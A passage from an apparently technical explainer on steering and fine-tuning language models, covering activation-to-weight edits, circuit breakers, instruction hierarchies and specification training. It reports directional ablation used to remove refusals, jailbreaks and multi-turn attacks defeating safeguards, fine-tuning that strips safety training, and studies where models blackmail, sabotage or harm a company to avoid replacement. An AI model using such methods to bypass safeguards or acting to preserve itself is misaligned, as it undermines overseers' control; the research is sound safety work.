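An operator can also limit damage to the answer by steering only the prompt tokens. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* describes PrOSV, which adds a vector to a few prompt tokens, usually the first two and the last two. As with LoReFT, the edits affect the answer only through attention. PrOSV has no gate, so it applies the same vector at the same strength to every prompt.

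PrOSV also trains $\alpha$ along with $v$, so the operator doesn't have to search for a strength for each new vector. Training both is difficult because they enter the model only as a product, and one can change so fast that the other is barely trained. The paper's analysis for very wide models implies that the learning rate for $\alpha$ should grow with the square root of the model's width and the rate for $v$ should shrink by the same factor. The starting values follow the same rule, so at width 4,096 the strength starts at a multiple of 64. The operator still has to tune these settings once for each model and layer.

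On AxBench, the best PrOSV vectors scored 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, slightly higher than the scores for vectors trained the same way but applied to every token (0.886 and 0.982). The difference was much larger when models had to solve arithmetic problems while expressing an unrelated concept. The table gives the share of correct answers and the AxBench score for vectors trained on example answers.

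| Method | Correct, Gemma 9B | Correct, Qwen 32B | Steering, Gemma 9B | Steering, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.0% | 97.0% | – | – |
| Prompt | 88.6% | 93.4% | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| Vector on every token | 8.6% | 6.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 68.4% | 78.2% | 0.49 | 1.04 |

Applying a vector to every token nearly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic. PrOSV preserved most of it, though a prompt did better on both measures. With the test's prompts of about 1,000 tokens, PrOSV's four edited tokens steered Gemma less than a vector on every token did, while the larger Qwen model still responded well to them. PrOSV was also easier to override than the strongest vectors applied to every token when the user's message tried to suppress the concept. A team using a small model with a long system prompt may therefore find that steering weakens, and should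 test the vector with prompts of the length it will use.

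## Writing a behavioural change into the weights

An activation edit needs a program that intervenes every time the model runs, so the online shop cannot use one if its hosting company accepts only a standard model file. An engineer can instead change the weights so that the model produces the edited activations by itself. For simple edits, the engineer can calculate the exact weight change with a line of algebra, but other edits need training.

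### From an activation edit to a weight edit

An MLP ends with a matrix $W$ that converts a hidden vector $m$ into the module's output. If the module also has a bias $b$, a constant vector that it adds for every token, the layer computes $h_\ell = h'_\ell + Wm + b$. Adding a steering vector after the layer gives

$$h_\ell + \alpha v = h'_\ell + Wm + (b + \alpha v)$$

Replacing $b$ with $b + \alpha v$ therefore has exactly the same effect. In the toy model, half of the formality vector (2, −1, 1) adds (1, −0.5, 0.5) to the bias. The new bias acts on every token, including the system prompt and the user's message, whereas Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the user's prompt. An engineer who tuned a vector only on the tokens after the prompt should test it again on all tokens before storing it in the bias.

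Many current models have no bias terms, but a weight edit can imitate one. The product $Wm$ is a sum of the columns of $W$, each multiplied by one entry of $m$. If entry $m_j$ has nearly the same value $\mu_j$ for every token, adding a vector $\Delta$ to column $j$ adds about $\mu_j\Delta$ to every output. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that gradient descent reaches this solution without being set up to do so. Syed trained a small number of weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a reasoning model without biases, so that it would no longer repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Much of the change was in columns multiplied by nearly constant entries in the first three layers. One of these entries had a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Syed then trained only four such columns and compared the result with three fixed vectors added to the unedited model. On 96 maths problems,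 the fixed vectors gave 45.8 per cent correct answers, the trained columns 42.7 per cent and the original model 11.5 per cent.

A push that varies with the input needs a rank-one matrix $ua^\top$, as in a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Here $u$ is a direction of length 1 in the residual stream, and $a$ is a list with one number for each entry of $m$:

$$(W + ua^\top)m = Wm + (a \cdot m)\,u$$

The edit's strength, $a \cdot m$, is linear in the input, so it cannot stay at zero over a whole range of inputs as a ReLU gate can.

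A weight edit can also remove a direction by projection. Setting $a = -W^\top u$ changes the matrix to $W - uu^\top W$, which removes the component along $u$ from each output. Directional ablation, as *WAQS* (2026) describes it, makes this edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, for example to remove a model's tendency to refuse. *WAQS* calls the edit input-independent, which is true of the change to the matrix, but the amount subtracted from each output depends on the input.

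### How far the equivalence extends

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked when an activation edit can reproduce fine-tuning in general. Most current MLPs compute

$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\,\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For small changes, altering $W_g$ or $W_u$ has an effect of the same form as shifting the input $h$. Altering $W_d$ adds a further term, $(\Delta W_d)m$, that a shift in the input does not supply. An edit after the MLP can supply it. Adila and colleagues prefer to edit later still, once the output has joined the residual stream, because the MLP accounted for only 40 to 70 per cent of the size of a layer's output. A small trained function at that point came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average,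 with 0.04 per cent of the parameters.

The two kinds of edit can still do different things. Suppose a layer turns a number $x$ into $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. It turns 2 into 4 and leaves −2 as it is. Retraining the weight that scales $F$ can change the 4 to any other number, but it can't change the −2, because $F(-2)$ is 0. Multiplying the layer's output by a constant changes both results by the same factor, so doubling it gives 8 and −4. Getting 2 and −4 takes both edits, multiplying $F$ by −1/2 and then doubling the output. Adila and colleagues gained up to 3.8 per cent over either method alone by training both together, with a constraint that kept them from learning the same change.

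Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves behind something close to a steering vector. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The activations differed even on the first few tokens of random text, and adding this difference to the activations made the model write text resembling the training data. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) builds on a finding that a prompt's influence corresponds mathematically to an implicit change in the weights.

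These links strengthen Ostermann and colleagues' case for treating steering as a form of model adaptation. Their argument rests on what the methods do, so it does not require them to be mathematically identical, and Adila and colleagues' example shows that they are not. Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for judging all the methods, including reliability, generalisation, specificity and reversibility, and complain that most studies compare steering methods only with each other or with prompts.

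### Training the activations towards or away from a direction

Standard fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model writes the desired words. An engineer can put the loss on the activations instead. *Representation Tuning*, a 2024 project on Llama 2 13B Chat, did this with cosine similarity. To tune a direction $v$ into the model, training penalises activations that deviate from it, in the simplest form with

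$$1 - \cos(h_\ell, v)$$

To tune a direction out, training penalises similarity to it. With the toy formality vector, the loss above is 1 for the casual activation (1, 2, 0) and about 0.26 for the formal activation (3, 1, 1). The loss reaches zero only when the activation is a positive multiple of $v$, with no component in any other direction. This probably explains why training to a very low loss produced nonsense.

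The project used PCA on true and false statements to find a direction for honesty. The first component only tracked whether the answer was the letter A or B, so the project used the second. Training changed two kinds of matrix in the attention modules. For comparison, the project used ordinary fine-tuning to train other copies of the model to give the right or wrong answer letter.

On plain true-or-false questions, ordinary fine-tuning made the model lie much more effectively than tuning towards dishonesty, which tended to make it call everything false or answer almost at random. But on questions about common misconceptions, tuning towards honesty beat ordinary fine-tuning and matched the best steering at run time. The effect was largest on everyday dilemmas. When asked how to explain lateness after a night of partying, the model tuned towards dishonesty blamed the traffic and invented a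 gridlock. The evidence for broad transfer is weak, because there were few such dilemmas and they were assessed qualitatively. Perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, generally rose by less than 1 per cent.

In 2024 Zou and several co-authors of *Representation Engineering* introduced representation rerouting, better known as "circuit breakers", to stop models from producing harmful content. It needs no chosen target direction. Let $h$ be the original model's activation and $\tilde h$ the activation of the model in training, on the same text. The two loss terms are

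$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h, \tilde h)\big), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \|h - \tilde h\|$$

The first term applies to harmful text and pushes the activation away from its original direction. The second applies to ordinary text and keeps the activation close to its original value. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two, gradually shifting weight from the first to the second.

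If a harmful activation was (1, 2, 0), the first loss is zero at (2, −1, 1), at (0, 0, 5) and at any other point perpendicular to the original. This loss does not train the model to refuse politely, so a model that starts on a harmful answer may break off into gibberish. Early results against single-message attacks were strong, but later researchers got harmful answers out of such models through conversations of several turns and through attacks optimised against the network's internals. Moving the activations seen in training evidently left the model with other ways to produce the same content.

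### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

The difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning can also serve as a vector. This task vector, an idea from 2022, is $\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Adding $\tau$ to a model's weights should give it what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it should do the reverse. For instance, a researcher can make a model less toxic by fine-tuning a copy on toxic text and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model's weights.

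A task vector contains everything that the training examples had in common. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, from 2025, deals with this by training two copies, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and subtracting one change from the other:

$$w = \tau^+ - \tau^- = \theta^+ - \theta^-, \qquad \theta_{\text{steered}} = \theta + k\,w$$

Suppose two weights start at 1. Training on formal letters about refunds moves them to 1.4 and 1.3, and training on casual letters about refunds moves them to 0.8 and 1.3. The formal task vector is (0.4, 0.3), and its second number comes from the refund content. Subtracting the casual task vector, (−0.2, 0.3), gives the contrast (0.6, 0), which removes the change due to refunds. A difference in means removes shared content from activations in the same way.

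According to the Paper Notes summary of *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, the training replies were answers to 40 questions, asked under system prompts that called for either the behaviour or its opposite. A language model then filtered out unclear cases, leaving 500 to 900 replies for each side. The method reduced sycophancy and, in another test, induced misaligned behaviour. The paper's abstract reports that weight steering often generalised further than activation steering, controlling behaviour more strongly out of distribution before general abilities declined.

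The advantage may not come from storing the change in the weights, since on AxBench, vectors trained by gradient descent also beat averaged ones without any weight edit. One control in the weight-steering experiments tests this by fine-tuning only the MLP biases, which is equivalent to training a fixed steering vector in each layer. Weight steering also requires two fine-tuning runs, while a difference in means requires none. The weight-steering paper also gives preliminary evidence that weight directions can reveal a worrying trait as it emerges in training, without the need to find a prompt that triggers it.

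### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) published a weight edit by GPT-6 Astra that made Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra could write Python code to inspect and change the weights, and could run the small model 50 times on batches of problems or texts. The small model got stuck in loops so often that 93 per cent of its MATH-500 answers reached the 32,768-token limit. Wang and colleagues point out that the prompt mentioned loops as a possible problem, but it did not explain how to fix them.

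Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the procedure from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each consisting of a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The difference between their average activations at one layer, scaled to length 1, became the loop direction $u$. Astra then edited the final MLP matrix in layers 15 and 19:

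$$W' = W - \alpha\,uu^\top W$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is directional ablation, and it raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9 to 33 per cent. At $\alpha = 3$ accuracy reached 48 per cent, while a random direction gave 12.5 per cent. The final version scored 55 per cent using $\alpha = 6$, applied only to the 64 columns (of 3,584) in each layer that wrote most strongly along $u$ in looping text. This multiplies each of those columns' component along $u$ by 1 − 6 = −5, so a column that pushed the model into a loop now pushes it the other way, five times as hard.

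The edit changed 131,072 weights, 0.016 per cent of the model. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell to 33 per cent.

Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that frontier models can "natively" read and write weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that for Qwen, Astra had written programs and run the model, as a human engineer would, and that it had worked from raw weights alone only in experiments on much smaller networks, with at most 172,000 weights.

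Wang and colleagues found that the edit is activation steering, and the rank-one algebra confirms this. The change to $W$ equals $ua^\top$, where $a_j$ is $-6\,(u \cdot w_j)$ for each edited column $w_j$ and zero for the rest, so adding $(a \cdot m)\,u$ to the activations at run time would produce the same outputs. Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's own answers.

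Barry's results suggest that the source of the texts matters less if somebody labels them well. Barry marked individual tokens in Qwen's answers as looping or productive with a simple repetition detector, and took the difference in means. To choose $a$, he replaced Astra's eight hours of trial and error with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. It looks for the smallest $a$, measured by the sum of its absolute values, that satisfies

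$$a \cdot m \le -\delta \ \text{ on looping tokens}, \qquad |a \cdot m| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ on productive tokens}$$

with a penalty where no choice of $a$ can meet every condition. The resulting edits changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored about as well.

| Edit, in Barry's tests | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
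| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's answers | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

The gains mostly reflect ability that Qwen already had. With its thinking mode switched off, the unedited model solved 41.0 per cent of MATH-500 in Syed's tests. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) points to the control experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, where Astra raised accuracy only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent. Maier also notes that each budget was tested only once and that running the small model more times did not always help. With 25 forward passes, Astra's edit reached just 14.1 per cent on MATH-500.

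Syed added a comparison with ordinary training, which the original experiment lacked. Under Astra's test conditions, changing 1,398 weights by gradient descent scored 45.7 per cent, against 52.1 per cent for Astra's edit. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained edit scored 39.5 per cent and Astra's 6.7 per cent, because the trained edit made the model finish early. Syed then combined Astra's edit with a larger trained edit of 139,750 weights. The combination scored 49.7 per cent at full strength, less than Astra's edit alone, but 62.2 per cent with the trained part at half strength. The strength of a weight edit therefore needs to be set as carefully as that of a steering vector. The trained edit also failed to carry over to programming problems, where the model finished fewer answers than before.

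### What permanence costs

Nobody is likely to want Qwen's loops back, so a permanent repair has little downside for its users. A permanent change would suit the shop less well, because it wanted formal answers one month and warm ones the next.

How easily the shop can undo a change depends on the edit. If it added $\alpha v$ to a bias, it can subtract it again. It could undo Astra's edit, apart from rounding errors, by dividing the edited columns' component along $u$ by −5. Directional ablation sets that component to zero, so no calculation on the edited matrix can recover it. There is also no formula for reversing training with a cosine loss. In these last two cases, the shop needs a copy of the original weights it changed.

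Ostermann and colleagues rate full fine-tuning as hard to reverse, and prompts, adapters and steering as easy to reverse. The difference is smaller if the shop keeps a copy of the original weights, because reloading them undoes any edit. But a single set of weights cannot serve both styles at once, which is also true of a model with a merged adapter, and the shop has to load and test a new version each time it changes its mind.

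A change that is hard for an attacker to undo can also be hard for the model's owner to undo. In *Representation Tuning*, the model tuned towards honesty was harder to steer towards dishonesty afterwards than the original, while ordinary fine-tuning gave no such protection. This is useful for a safety feature, but if formality behaved the same way, the shop would find it harder to make its formal model warm.

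A change in the weights also may not last through further training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes the original behaviour returning after fine-tuning, even though the weight edit had not been reversed. If the shop fine-tunes its formal model on new product information, it has to check the tone of the replies again, because the edit could still be in the weights but no longer work.

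## Fine-tuning a model to follow changing instructions

An operator that fine-tunes a formal style into a model's weights has to change the weights again when it wants warm answers. Fine-tuning can instead teach the model to take its style from the context, so that the online shop only has to rewrite a sentence in its system prompt. This training is a large part of why prompting works. It covers far more kinds of instruction than one operator needs, so the model's developer does most of it.

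### Making the right answer depend on the instruction

Every training example now has three parts: an instruction $s$ from the operator, a question $x$ from a user and a desired reply $y$. Training maximises

$$\sum_{(s,x,y)} \log P_\Phi(y \mid s, x)$$

This is the objective of supervised fine-tuning with the instruction $s$ written separately. Whether the model learns to follow $s$ depends on the data. Suppose the question "Can I return these shoes?" appears twice, once with an instruction to be formal and a formal reply, and once with an instruction to be warm and a warm reply. A model that ignores the instruction can at best give each reply a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per example. A model that uses the instruction can bring the loss close to zero. If every example carries the same instruction, both models can reach the same loss, so training does not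 teach the model to use it.

The developer therefore needs training data with many different instructions and answers that change with them, and has to test the model on instructions outside that data. The test results depend partly on how much these instructions differ from the training ones. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which builds control into pretraining, compares its model with one fine-tuned on 361,018 conversations, each with a written instruction in the prompt. The same template produced the training and test instructions, which gives the fine-tuned model an advantage it would not have with an operator's own wording.

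### Attribute scores

An early version of this training used numbers as instructions. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) described each reply by seven scores from 0 to 9, including quality, humour and toxicity. They first trained a model to predict these scores, using 48,800 conversations that people had rated, and then used it to score another 348,600 unrated conversations. Next, they fine-tuned a language model to produce each reply from the question and the reply's scores. Finally, they sampled new replies with quality set to 9, scored them and trained the language model once more.

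This method can learn from bad replies, because they are labelled with low scores and the user can ask for a reply that scores 9. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 80 questions. Including scores in the training data raised the model's result from 79.7 to 96.2 per cent of the points that GPT-4 gave ChatGPT 3.5.

The evidence for control is more limited. On 100 conversations chosen to provoke bad answers, a classifier's average toxicity score rose from 0.063 at the lowest toxicity setting to 0.104 at the highest. Dong and colleagues tested humour with only two prompts. With humour at 9, the model told a joke on request, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. They suggest this could suit a formal chatbot, although the setting also overrode the user's request.

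Training on scored replies does not check that new replies match the requested scores, as *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, samples several replies and trains the model towards a target distribution. By Bayes' rule, the target for attributes $a$ is

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

so a reply counts for more if the scoring model finds the requested attributes in it. Neither version can go beyond its list of attributes. The shop could set humour to 0, but it could not ask for two sentences on the return policy.

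### Varied system messages

System messages written in ordinary language remove that restriction. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) found that open models of the time adapted poorly to unfamiliar system messages. They suspected that developers had trained these models with one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

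Janus is a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 197,000 examples, each containing a system message, a user request and a reply. About 66,000 requests came from existing datasets, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system messages for each. Every message combined preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For example, one message for a request to compare the lengths of two strings in Python described a mentor whose audience knows basic programming and benefits from seeing several solutions. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a reply to fit each message.

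The same data also supply pairs for preference training. The preferred reply fits the system message, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the rejected one to the same request under a different system message. Since the rejected reply may be good in itself, the model has to use the system message to tell which is better.

On 921 new system messages, GPT-4 Turbo gave Janus an average score of 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.93 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Preference training raised Janus's score to 4.24. GPT-4 Turbo had also written the training replies, so it may have favoured a model that imitates it. But human evaluators also rated Janus as good as or better than Mistral's version in about three-quarters of comparisons.

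Lee and colleagues also varied the training data to find out what caused the improvement. Training on ordinary helpful replies with a default message gave a score of 3.87. Training on replies that varied with the hidden preferences gave 4.01 without the messages and 4.17 with them. About half of the gain therefore came from the varied replies and half from showing the model which message each one answered.

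The test messages were new, but each was written for a particular request. The shop needs one message that works for every customer, including those whose questions it did not foresee, and we can learn little about that from Janus's score.

### Safety rules that change with the deployment

Most developers train a model on one set of safety rules, but those rules may not suit some operators. A game studio may need violent scenes, while a publisher in a country that prohibits alcohol may want stories without it. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) put the rules in the system prompt and trained the model to follow whichever rules appear there. Their example rules for a game studio allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

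The researchers sorted risky content into eight categories. A set of rules can allow any combination of these categories, which gives 256 possible sets, and the researchers used ten templates to write them out as 2,560 texts. They paired each training request with four sets of rules, some that allowed what the request called for and some that did not. GPT-4o and a copy without its safety training then wrote candidate replies.

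Zhang and colleagues added up penalties for each reply and preferred the reply with the lower total. A reply received a small penalty for each kind of allowed risk it contained, a larger one for failing to address the request, and the largest for each kind of forbidden risk. Suppose these penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3. A violent scene then receives 0.1 under rules that allow violence and 3 under rules that forbid it, while a refusal receives 1 in both cases. The preferred reply is therefore the scene if the rules allow violence and the refusal if they forbid it. The final dataset had 122,000 pairs of replies, which Zhang and colleagues used first for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies and then for direct preference optimisation.

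A reply's score is its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, multiplied by 1 if the reply followed the rules and by −1 if it broke them. A refusal scores zero. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on new rules about weapons, drugs and sexual content, topics that the training data left out.

| Method | Score, familiar rules | Score, new rules | Helpful and allowed, new rules | Helpful but forbidden, new rules |
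|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.182 | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Rules and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.238 | 0.189 | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| Supervised and preference training | 0.408 | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone made the model much more helpful but much more likely to break the rules. Adding preference training halved the violations, but the full method still gave forbidden answers 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.9 per cent for a prompt. In the score, one helpful answer cancels one violation, but an operator that publishes children's books would probably weigh them differently. Human evaluators also graded answers to 200 realistic requests, under rules that specialists had written separately from the training data. They found 77 per cent helpful and allowed, and 8 per cent helpful but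 forbidden.

Models seem to need specific training to follow safety rules in a prompt, with some cases where the correct answer is to help and others where it is to hold back. Removing a model's existing safety training does not make it follow the operator's rules. GPT-4o without its safety training scored almost as well as before on a general test of instruction following, but with the familiar rules in its prompt, it gave helpful answers that the rules forbade 24.1 per cent of the time.

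### When the operator and the user disagree

A customer may ask a shop's chatbot for a long explanation when the shop has told it to write two lines. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models were easy to attack because they gave text from users and web pages the same priority as the developer's instructions. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as web search.

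"The Instruction Hierarchy" trains a model differently on lower-priority instructions that are consistent with higher-priority ones and on those that conflict with them. For consistent instructions, it splits a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, places the parts in different messages, and trains the model to give the answer to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction, or to refuse if that is impossible.

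The method improved resistance to attempts to extract the system message by 63 per cent. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, improved by over 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Training also worked much better than a system message that spelled out the same priorities. However, the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks.

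In 2026 OpenAI published a newer training set. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, keep the Model Spec's order of system, developer and user messages and put tool output at the bottom. They define the priority rule with sets, working from the top level down. Let $S$ be the set of replies still allowed, which at first contains every possible reply, and let $C$ be the set of replies that satisfy the next level's instructions. The new set of allowed replies is

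$$S' = S \cap C \ \text{ if } S \text{ and } C \text{ overlap}, \qquad S' = S \ \text{ if they do not}$$

If the shop limits replies to two sentences and a customer asks for Polish, a reply of one or two sentences in Polish satisfies both. If the customer asks for ten paragraphs, no reply can satisfy both, so the model ignores the customer's request. This rule has to apply to each instruction separately. Otherwise, if a customer asked for ten paragraphs in Polish, the model would ignore the request for Polish too.

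Guo and colleagues wanted to train the model to resolve conflicts rather than to solve hard tasks, so they used simple instructions that a short program can check, such as including a particular word or keeping a PIN secret. During training, a second language model wrote user or tool messages to try to make the model break its instruction, and reinforcement learning rewarded replies that followed it. Some tasks were harmless but looked forbidden, such as revealing a password that the system message says is not confidential, so that the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

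GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, improved its average score from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent on 16 tests of how well it follows the hierarchy. The table shows some of the results on tasks that were not used in training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User contradicts system message | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| User contradicts developer message | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Developer contradicts system message | 0.86 | 0.86 |
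| Harmless requests in a password game | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Comparison with OpenAI's o1 on chat questions | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Users' preferences about style | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The last two rows matter to an operator that wants pleasant customer service, because the training made answers slightly less appealing. Including harmless tasks limited this kind of side effect. Training without them raised average resistance to conflicting instructions slightly, to 95.7 per cent, but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent.

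Attackers can still get the trained model to break its instructions. When 127 paid testers could refine their attacks, they succeeded in 11.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 36.2 per cent for the original model. Using the same model to check each reply lowered the trained model's rate to 7.1 per cent. An attacking model trained specifically against the new version of GPT-5-Mini also succeeded more often as its training continued.

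Programs can check only clear-cut rules, so Guo and colleagues left ambiguous conflicts out of the training. Anthropic's example of the French-speaking user and the instruction to use formal English is one such conflict. The instructions for the checking model include a rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so the shop could in principle switch from formal to warm mid-conversation by sending a new developer message. However, none of the reported scores separately measures how well the model follows such changes.

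Two later methods refine the training signal. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of priority and makes the loss depend on how serious a violation is. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) starts with two conflicting instructions for processing text, such as (in an invented example) capitalizing it and reversing its words. Python programs carry out both instructions to produce one correct and one incorrect answer for preference training, so no language model is needed to write or judge the answers.

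### Training on a written specification

OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution also cover a model's general behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. One way to train a model to follow such a document is to train it on examples of correct behaviour. The alternative is to train it on the text and the reasons behind it, in the hope that the model will apply them to cases that no example covers.

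Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains reasoning models to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that strong reasoning models give safer answers when the safety policy is in the prompt, but that a complete policy makes the prompt very long. *STAR-1* (2025) describes a way to do this training with about a thousand examples. It starts with a written policy for each of eight categories of risk. A language model assigns each request to one or more categories, then writes the reasoning and final answer for the new model to imitate.

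In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested how much such reasoning adds to examples of good behaviour. In fictional situations where Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it did so 22 per cent of the time on average. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. The best set of replies that also discussed the assistant's ethics and values lowered it to about 3 per cent.

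In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution. Training on three million tokens of this advice did as well as training on 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. Without the final step in producing the data, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent rather than about 1 per cent. The rewriting may have improved more than the explanations, so this difference does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

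A cleaner test keeps the examples fixed and changes only the explanation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

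They also applied the method to an AI agent that learns it may be replaced and can harm the company or its staff to prevent this. Training on documents about a specification, followed by fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning in the style of deliberative alignment, without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48 and 14 per cent. But with enough fine-tuning data, Qwen3's rate fell to nearly zero with or without the documents, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs.

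Explaining rules is also not clearly better than making them more detailed. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that split them into many subrules. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour. Explanations worked better against one error, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this error fell from 20 per cent with bare rules to 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations.

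OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on documents about systems that behave badly. The two copies differed on questions similar to the documents but hardly differed in agent tasks, and the copy trained on bad examples sometimes behaved better.

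The documents in that experiment included the AI's reasons, so a lack of reasons cannot explain the failure. They did not, however, present a specification for the model to follow, and the researchers deliberately left out later safety training. Li and colleagues found that training on documents worked far less well without fine-tuning on matching conversations, which would fit the OpenAI result. But Kutasov and colleagues reduced misalignment by training on fictional stories, followed only by general chat training, so the disagreement remains partly unexplained.

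In all these experiments, the developer chooses the principles. Zhang and colleagues object that changing such a constitution requires new training. The approach is therefore unsuitable for letting the shop choose between formal and warm answers, but useful for rules that should stay the same whatever the shop wants.

### Limits that an operator cannot move

A model that follows any operator will also follow a bad one. For example, Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic's assessment of Claude 4 during training found it more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Janus's flexibility may make it easier to jailbreak, and they put a statement about harmlessness in every training message to counter this.

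A developer can restrict who gets control and over what. Dong and colleagues suggest letting users change only some attributes unless they show an acceptable reason for needing the others, such as needing toxicity to write a game villain. Zhang and colleagues would accept safety rules only from authorised people in an organisation. The model's provider would review the rules and change them if necessary, and end users could never edit them. A review takes time, but the shop would need one only when it changed its safety rules, not its tone.

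The provider can also put its own rules above the operator's. When Guo and colleagues placed a safety policy in the system message, training on IH-Challenge reduced GPT-5-Mini's unsafe behaviour from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, but those tests involved unsafe requests from users. In conflicts between the system message and an operator's developer message, the test that matters most for controlling a bad operator, training did not improve on the original score of 0.86. This suggests that better resistance to users does not automatically carry over to operators.

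Training the limits into the weights protects them from a rewritten prompt, but not from an operator who can fine-tune the model. Zhang and colleagues themselves used fine-tuning to remove the safety training of Llama and GPT-4o. A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore has to control its use too, which a developer cannot do after releasing the weights.

Limits in the weights can also vary in strength. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained LoRA adapters and steering vectors on synthetic documents about a constitution and subtracted versions trained on control documents. The resulting adapters and vectors defended models against jailbreaks better than prompts and other steering methods did, especially in long conversations, even though the training data contained no harmful requests. A provider can increase their strength for a riskier deployment, but the model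 will then refuse more harmless requests.

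## Limiting what a narrow fine-tune teaches besides its target

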